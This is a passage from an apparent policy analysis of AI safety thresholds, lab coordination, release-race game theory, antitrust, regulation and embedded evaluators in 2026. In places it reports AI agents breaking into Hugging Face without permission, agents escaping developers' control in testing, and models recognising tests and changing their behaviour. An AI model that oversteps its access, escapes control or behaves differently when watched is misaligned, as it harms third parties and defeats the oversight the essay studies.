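Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, which might be what people can do without AI, what they could do with 2023 models, or what they can do with a competitor's model today. Williams and her co-authors consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure, partly because it is easier to estimate than total risk, but they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. They write that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

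There is a reasonable argument for an AI developer to lower its safeguards when a rival's are weaker. Suppose the rival's model will help anyone carry out a certain cyber attack. The developer can spend months on safeguards for an equally capable model, but every attacker it turns away can get the same help from the rival. The safeguards also cost money and obstruct some legitimate work, and irritated customers may move to the less protected model. Anthropic argued that in such a case the extra risk from lowering its own safeguards would be "small".

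That conclusion assumes that attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and her co-authors call the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. In a hypothetical case, 100 criminal groups want help and 70 of them use the rival's model, while the other 30 have never heard of it or cannot get it to work. If the second developer drops its safeguards, the number of groups with help rises from 70 to 100, an increase of 43%.

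The argument is weaker still for accidents, such as a model giving harmful medical advice, because the harm tends to grow with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. It is weakest for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, adding a second with the same independent chance nearly doubles the total risk, and the two might also interact. A clause limited to misuse, and to models that attackers already know and can download, would be much easier to defend than one covering every kind of harm.

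A developer may also lack the facts it needs about its rival. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them. Judging a competitor's model from press releases is harder, and some of the competitor's safeguards may be secret. Suppose each of six developers has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a rival is less careful and loosening its own safeguards in response. If their errors are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one developer loosens its safeguards by mistake. The others would then have an actual reason to conclude that a rival is less careful.

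Small increases in risk would add up even with perfect information. In a hypothetical example, four developers' models together carry a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and each developer allows itself any change that raises the current total by no more than a tenth.

| Developer making a change | Total before | Total after | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00% | 1.10% | 10% |
| B | 1.10% | 1.21% | 21% |
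| C | 1.21% | 1.33% | 33% |
| D | 1.33% | 1.46% | 46% |
| A again | 1.46% | 1.61% | 61% |

After ten such changes the total is 2.6%, and every developer can truthfully report that none of its changes raised the risk by more than a tenth. Measuring from a fixed baseline would reveal the rise. If the four had agreed to keep the total below 1.25%, for example, C's change would have broken the limit. OpenAI's High threshold for biology has a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, but its clause on rivals sets no date from which to measure an increase in overall risk.

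OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. But the least careful developer still sets the level that everyone else has to exceed, and one careless release could lead several companies to weaken their safeguards at once.

Using such a clause could also make a company liable for damages. If it recognised a risk, installed safeguards and then removed them, it could hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Arguing that somebody else would have caused the harm anyway will not always work either. Williams and her co-authors compare the situation to that of a miner who worked at five asbestos mines, any two of which would have made him ill. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold each employer liable, although no single employer's precautions would have saved him.

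### A game between two developers

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described the developers' position with a standard term from game theory. Each side does better by breaking ranks whatever the other does, but if both do, both end up worse off than if neither had. The table gives invented payoffs for two developers, each with a model that has reached a threshold. A's payoff comes first.

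| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding. In either case A gets 1 more by releasing than by holding, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held.

A penalty can change this. If outsiders detect a forbidden release half the time, the penalty must exceed 2 for the developer's expected loss to outweigh the gain of 1 from releasing. Above that level, holding is the better choice whatever the rival does. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 10, so better monitoring can greatly reduce the penalty needed.

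No authority can fine a company for breaking a voluntary agreement, but its rival can respond by releasing too, and keep doing so with later models. A developer that breaks the agreement gains 1 at first and loses 2 in every round after the rival notices. If the rival always notices, restraint is the better choice as long as each round has at least a one in three chance of being followed by another. If the rival notices half the time, the chance must be at least one in two. The threat of retaliation cannot deter a release that settles the market permanently, because there are no later rounds, and this is also when the developer has the most to gain.

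A clause on rivals is a threat of this kind. It spares the careful developer the payoff of 0. It also gives the rival a reason to hold, provided the rival knows about the clause and would lose something if both released. But the developer will carry out the threat by mistake if it misreads what its rival has done.

The payoffs are open to argument. Suppose releasing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, because the developer's leaders count some of the public harm as their own loss. Each developer would then hold unless it expected the other to release. Good evidence that the other will hold would be enough to keep each one holding, so monitoring is worth building even where nobody has the power to punish.

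### A race to release first

The simple game leaves out timing. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, modelled two developers who each choose when to release. A model gets better with development time, though by less and less, and a better model does less harm. Whoever releases first takes the larger share of the market. Each developer's profit is:

profit = e^(−rt) × value of the model at time t × market share

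The first term shrinks as the release time t grows, because later income is discounted at a rate r. Public harm does not appear in the formula, so the developers ignore it. Each developer would like to wait but fears that the other will release first, so both release too early. Qi's baseline example assumes that the first to release gets 70% of the market. The last column follows from Qi's formula for quality.

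| Arrangement | Release time | Quality, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.38 | 32% |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 54% |
| Credible voluntary commitments | 2.40 | 91% |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 93% |

Voluntary commitments do almost as well as a legal standard here, but only because Qi assumes they are credible, meaning others can see a breach and punish it. If they are not credible, the developers ignore them and release at 0.38.

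The units of time do not correspond to months or years, and the inputs are illustrations rather than estimates. The release time depends heavily on these inputs. If the first developer to release gets 55% of the market instead of 70%, the same equations give an unregulated release time of 1.05 instead of 0.38. With three developers and a 70% share for the first, it falls to about 0.17. Qi concludes that more competition makes releases less safe, which would put antitrust policy at odds with safety.

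Qi also claims that a compulsory waiting period makes matters worse, and calls this the paper's most striking result. Developers must stop improving a model once they submit it for review, so they supposedly submit it earlier to keep their place in the race. The paper's algebra does not support this. A fixed wait reduces the leader's and the follower's profits by the same proportion, so it cancels out of the comparison between them. Developers should therefore submit a model when they would otherwise have released it, and the public gets the same model later. The paper is a preliminary draft that has not been peer reviewed.

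The theory's most important assumption for safety thresholds is that a better model is always less harmful. This makes sense for faults that more testing removes. But capability thresholds exist because a more capable model can be more dangerous, and extra months of development might push a model past the threshold. The theory therefore describes a race to release half-tested products fairly well, but it is a poor guide to whether a developer should release a well-made model that can help people build weapons.

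### Giving defenders a head start

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) assumed the opposite, that capability helps attackers as well as defenders. In their model, one developer has a new AI model that is good at finding software flaws. The developer can release it to everyone, keep it from everyone, or give it to defenders some weeks before the public. Attackers and defenders then race over each flaw. Both have to find it. The attacker then has to build a working attack, while the defender has to write, test and ship a patch and wait for users to install it.

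Each step's weekly chance of success depends on the AI model. At the average rates the researchers used for Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about seven weeks to prepare an attack on a single flaw, while a defender needs about ten to ship a patch. If attackers have only the older Claude Opus 4.6, they need nearly 12 weeks, so the patch will usually arrive first. Defenders therefore benefit considerably from getting a better model first, but gain little if attackers get it at the same time.

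For Mythos Preview with two flaws, the developer's best choice was a head start of 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 with immediate public release. With one flaw, the best head start was about 12 weeks. For each pair of successive models, some head start was better than none in 80% to 95% of the simulations.

The result is less well tested than those percentages suggest. Nobody can observe the weekly chances of success, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 estimate those chances from test results while playing a panel of five security experts. The spread between the five answers shows how much one AI model varies across roles, not how much real experts disagree. The researchers also had no data on what delay costs a developer, so they tried a range of values and set the main one at a level where the choice was not obvious. The pace at which users install patches, about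 nine weeks for full coverage, does come from industry data. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than the number of weeks, as Landolt and his co-authors accept.

The model also assumes that the developer cares about defenders' losses and has no rivals. The researchers leave competition between developers for future work, but events in April 2026 suggest how much it could matter. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview with access for selected partners, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days later. GPT-5.5's safeguards limited what attackers could get from it, but a 24-week head start loses much of its value if a comparable model is public that soon.

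### The letter of July 2026

In the months after the Hugging Face break-in, people at the leading companies began to ask for joint restraint. They first did so in a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees had signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary.

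The signatories agreed on little beyond that, and the text doesn't call for a pause, according to The Decoder. It describes a prisoner's dilemma in which every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the means to coordinate do not exist. Some signatories wanted much more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down", according to Axios.

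The letter contains no checkable promise, because the signatories are individuals and their companies did not bind themselves. OpenAI did issue a statement, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world would at some point need to pace AI development and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the day it appeared, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191, Meta for 62 and all other employers combined for 18. Support at four American companies is a start, but it would not restrain other companies, including Chinese ones.

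### The endorsements of September 2026

By September, company heads were making similar appeals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives who believed they could not safely slow the race on their own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He proposed that companies first admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments finally extend the limits worldwide, including to authoritarian states.

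Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk of xAI supported him the same day. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to those who endorsed some version of the idea. These endorsements committed them to much less than the headlines implied. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Altman promised to match only the first step, and that Musk wrote only "Dario is right", without backing any particular policy. Nobody agreed to a limit on capability or a date for one.

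A promise to embed evaluators is still useful because outsiders can confirm whether the evaluators are there. In the two-developer game, they would raise the chance of detection. But an evaluator at one company can't detect a release planned at another, so the benefit depends on how many rivals admit evaluators. It also depends on whether people believe the evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* alleges that METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has indirect ties to him through a funder, and reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

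Meanwhile, Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* observed that Anthropic and OpenAI were still competing for market dominance before planned share sales. It contrasts them with the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on precautions for new DNA technologies. It argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but that commercial rivals rarely do.

### Pachocki's proposal for a common limit

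On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a capability threshold for the whole industry. Developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

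He wanted to base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The usual form is its logarithm:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Lower scores mean better predictions. The table gives OpenAI's figures as reported by The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The third column converts each score into a typical probability, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

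| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities that OpenAI cannot yet name |

Unlike tests of particular skills, perplexity may signal abilities that nobody has thought to test for. But the score does not show what those abilities will be, and Pachocki acknowledged that earlier ones had not been obvious in advance. He also listed several weaknesses, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*. Developers use different test data, the lowest achievable score is unknown, and letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering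 its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system.

Outsiders also cannot yet compare companies. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, and Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that scores on different data are not directly comparable. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored only 0.08 apart, so a modest difference between two sets of test data could hide a generation of progress. An independent body could keep a secret set of text and run every developer's models on it. It would also need to check that no company had held back its best model, which embedded evaluators could help with.

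Altman backed the proposal, but The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to it. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a starting date. The proposal therefore names a quantity and outlines an action, but it sets no level and makes nobody responsible for enforcement. Making the proposal put OpenAI at a small disadvantage, because publishing its scores gave competitors a clearer view of its position. Pachocki thought this was worth it to get shared safety measures started.

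### Antitrust law and China

American developers who agree to slow down together may violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which restricts agreements between competitors that restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions, such as the one for cooperative research, give only partial protection. Miller reports that Amodei asked for a waiver so that competing companies could discuss joint limits.

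Critics see that request as self-serving. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse". The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, because established companies could afford rules that would crush newcomers. These critics distrust arguments like Qi's model, in which having fewer developers makes releases safer. The model's inputs are invented, so it is a weak basis for protecting anyone from competition.

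An agreement could be designed to meet part of the objection. Companies that privately agree on launch dates are acting much like a cartel. If an outside body published a safety test that any developer, including a newcomer, could pass, rivals would have less chance to divide up the market. Regulation would go further, since it would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. Amodei called it the most effective method and set out principles for legislation in November.

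American law would not bind Chinese developers, and President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Anthropic shares some of that concern, and argued in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and that they have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient. The size of that lead limits how long American companies could hold back together without being overtaken. If the lead were, hypothetically, nine months, a three-month pause would use up at most a third of it, while a year-long pause would need China's agreement. Governments could check compliance with such an agreement by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them, but they would have to build the tracking system before the pause began.

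## Outside checks: law, audit and disclosure

Outside checks can help a developer prove that it is keeping to its safety threshold and help others find out if it isn't. Disclosure makes a departure from the threshold visible, and legal penalties give the developer a reason to avoid one. A regulator that has to approve each release can prevent departures by companies that obey the law.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would gain $50 million by releasing a model without the tests its safety framework requires. If it has to publish what it did, it will lose $30 million in contracts, so it still comes out $20 million ahead by skipping the tests. If it also faces a 50% chance of a $60 million fine, its expected loss rises to $60 million and it does better to run the tests. A regulator that can block the release doesn't have to estimate these amounts, because the developer can't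 sell the model until it has finished testing.

Any of these checks can fail if the checker doesn't understand the system. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for overseeing AI. One covers COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its maker keeps the method secret, but anyone trained in statistics could assess it if the maker disclosed it. Disclosure helps less with the most capable models, because some of them recognise a test and change their behaviour. Even full access to such a model and its training records does not solve that problem.

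Rost rated accountability as strong at the FDA, which reviews evidence before a medical device goes on sale and can later withdraw its permission. Most of the AI devices it has authorised are narrow enough for its reviewers to assess. Oversight of frontier AI looked much weaker, but Rost made all the ratings alone, and six cases can't show whether the gap comes from the difficulty of the models or the weakness of the institutions.

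### When a regulator relies on the company

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, could have withheld approval from the Boeing 737 MAX, but it approved the aircraft. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data, and the pilots could not override it.

Barkett and colleagues trace the design to competitive pressure. Airbus had announced a new version of its A320, and Boeing could respond faster and more cheaply by modifying the 737 than by designing a new aircraft. If the FAA certified the MAX as a variant of the existing 737, airlines would also avoid expensive simulator training. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing later gave it more power over the aircraft and made it rely on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as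 acceptable.

Boeing employees acting as the FAA's representatives did much of the safety analysis and certification work that the FAA was supposed to oversee. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns about certification. After decades of mostly successful cooperation, the FAA trusted Boeing instead of checking for itself.

The arrangement made some sense because Boeing's staff knew the aircraft best. AI regulators face the same difficulty, since people learn to evaluate the most capable models largely by building them. But a regulator that relies on a company's experts still needs some of its own. They should compare the finished design with the one the regulator first assessed, because each in a series of small changes can look acceptable when compared only with the previous version.

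Barkett and colleagues want AI evaluators who don't depend on developers for access or money. They point to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents independently of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. That model suits incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in better than release decisions, because accident investigators start work after the harm has happened.

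Governments can come under commercial pressure too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California therefore had a reason to be lenient with both companies, but it still sued OpenAI.

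### What binds developers in December 2026

California's SB 53 law requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The penalty is up to $1 million for each breach, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026). The table compares SB 53 with the European Union's AI Act and the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

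| | What developers must do | Who checks | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per breach | Since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
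| White House accord | Accept independent outside auditors | The auditors | None in law | Since September 2026 |

New York's RAISE Act, which resembles California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

None of these sets a level of dangerous capability at which every developer must stop. The EU comes closest, because the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers can also follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the code still defines its own risk tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable, but it has to justify those choices to the AI Office.

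SB 53 turns a company's own threshold into a legal duty, which is a real gain over a voluntary promise but gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. A developer that promises "appropriate" safeguards can nearly always argue that it complied, but a breach would be plain if it had promised to act at two successes in 20 runs and didn't. Stelling and her co-authors found plenty of vague wording in frameworks from before the law took effect, so the law didn't create the problem, but it may make it worse. A legislature could reduce this effect by requiring every framework to state a measurement, a level and an action.

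### A complaint and a lawsuit against OpenAI

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons ranging from chemical to nuclear, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would give each risk a level from one to three, which would determine the safeguards. The Midas Project found no such levels in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra.

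OpenAI replied that it complies with the law. It had assessed the models under its *Preparedness Framework*, and it said the newer document explains how those practices match its legal duties. This might be a good answer for hacking, where the company put Astra at the highest level it has. But according to the Midas Project, the *Preparedness Framework* has no separate assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI may have no practice for that risk to match to its legal duties.

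A fine would hardly have changed OpenAI's plans. The state could demand at most $12 million, even if it counted each of the four missing levels for each of the three models as a separate breach. In the earlier invented example, each week of delay cost the developer $20 million, so paying the fine would be cheaper than delaying for a week. However, a finding that the developer had broken the law might do it more harm through lost contracts and trust.

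On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its handling of dangerous models, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the two claims. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing and by letting its agents into other organisations' systems without permission. He also argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had published technical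 and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

If the state wins on the first claim, safety promises that developers describe as voluntary will carry more legal risk. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders changing how OpenAI works. The orders and the profits matter far more than the penalties. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant.

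OpenAI itself supplied the count of incidents, which could discourage other companies from keeping one. American pilots reported far fewer near-collisions after they lost their immunity from prosecution. Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault reporting system for AI, modelled on aviation's. A state could also encourage companies to report incidents without excusing their conduct, by punishing them much more heavily for incidents they hide than for those they disclose.

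### Evaluators inside the companies

Lawsuits come after the harm, but an embedded evaluator can look for problems while the developer is still training the model. Under the plan Amodei published in September, a permanent team of outsiders would have access similar to that of employees. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine both the training process and finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

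The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to put at least $1 billion into AI safety over five years, which The American Conservative incorrectly described as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion.

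METR is a more independent choice because it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free use of their models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun work inside the company. On 16 November, the day of the California lawsuit, OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

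| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and selects the staff Apollo may speak to |
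| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Reply to redactions | METR can question them publicly without revealing what they cover | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's terms and the lower tiers of access at Anthropic. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in that tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because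 they feared leaks of trade secrets.

METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI said the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord.

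Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access fell short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's commitment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, noting that OpenAI must approve in advance the models, documents and researchers that Transluce can use. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The terms support the criticism, because an evaluator who may talk only to people the company has selected is unlikely to meet the tester whose objection the company overruled. Apollo also can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

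Even generous access is of little use to a team that is too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thought six people could not audit a leading AI developer. He noted that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with bank examiners, who work in much larger teams. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports his view. Three outside researchers had six days on site and more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One researcher wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

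In an invented example, a developer makes 1,000 safety decisions in a year, and ten of them break its own rules. Evaluators who examine 60 decisions at random have a 46% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If they examine 300, the chance is about 97%. A small team would do better to start with the decisions where the company had the most reason to break a rule than to choose at random. It could identify those decisions from a register of every waiver and every result that reached a threshold.

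### METR's review of Anthropic

Before its staff moved in, METR had begun a separate investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This followed a review in May, in which METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and its own earlier work had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

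For the November review, METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. It saw data on training and computing and the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. It found that scores on Anthropic's combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR put the acceleration at about twofold but thought anything from 1.3 to three times was plausible, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

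METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It roughly guessed that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of it, so without AI Anthropic would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR found no significant shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress in the following year, but it was not very confident in this because its view had changed several times during the review. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, much as it had treated the survey in May.

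The index covers tasks that are easy to mark, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison.

Outsiders could not have calculated METR's figure themselves, because anyone who judges a developer only by the products it sells will always be somewhat behind. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released a small model, Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training runs finished between July and October.

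For the review, METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This is the best evidence so far that outsiders with deep access can find what a company's published documents leave out.

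METR could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of progress due largely to automation. METR's estimate was 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which left room for reasonable disagreement. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the review and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had set a trigger of 1.5 as a safety margin, METR's estimate would have required action whether or not the threshold itself had been crossed.

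The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and by METR's account it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

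That second reason is serious, because publishing methods for faster AI development could increase the risk METR was studying. But a company could also give it for hiding almost anything. Anthropic could let a second evaluator, chosen by somebody else, read the full version and report only whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Readers would then depend on two independent judgments, and rivals would learn nothing useful.

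### Mandatory testing and the power to block a model

Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, and no law would require it to find a replacement, though Amodei has proposed laws that would. In June 2026 he called for compulsory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under the framework Anthropic published at the time, developers would have to issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, and an agency could block risky models.

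On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing the most advanced development. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would carry out rigorous tests. Regulators could also stop a company from training or releasing a model that had reached certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to the essay as quoted by WPXI. This would be the strongest of the three kinds of check, because the company would no longer control the threshold.

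The speed limit is the most specific part. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait and voluntarily delayed its next training run. The longer wait would matter much more, because Anthropic finished training three internal models in about four months. With a 90-day wait, its researchers would often be working with a model one or two generations old.

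Critics object that such laws would protect the companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules only the richest laboratories can afford would let them "close the club behind them", as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) paraphrased him. He also complained that Amodei had not explained who would oversee the regulators. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) had already argued, in response to Amodei's September essay, that large companies can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than newcomers can.

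The objection about cost is partly right. Suppose testing and audits cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. Limiting the law to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but it would still apply to a newcomer once its model became good enough to compete with the leaders. A government could pay for the tests, or charge developers in proportion to their revenue.

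Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to examine the details, but Amodei has taken two positions that a company seeking only to protect itself would normally oppose. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him arguing that complying with AI laws should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules than the federal government.

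Others think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz supported compulsory tests and reports but doubted they would have much effect. The leading developers already test their models before release, and he thought a reluctant company could easily write a risk report that technically complied with the law. How much effect the tests have depends on whether failing one automatically stops a release or only starts a discussion.

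The value of an outside test also depends on who picks the tester. Suppose five licensed testers, judging independently, would each correctly fail a dangerous model 80% of the time. If the government assigns one of them, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can quietly approach all five and hire the most lenient, the chance that at least one would pass it is 67%. Anthropic's June framework sought to prevent this "evaluator shopping" with a system for rating and assigning evaluators, according to The Decoder. It also required at least one evaluator to have no financial ties to the developer. Three months later, Anthropic chose Accenture as its own first evaluator, which would have trouble qualifying as the one without financial ties.

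## Judging the release and training decisions of 2025 and 2026

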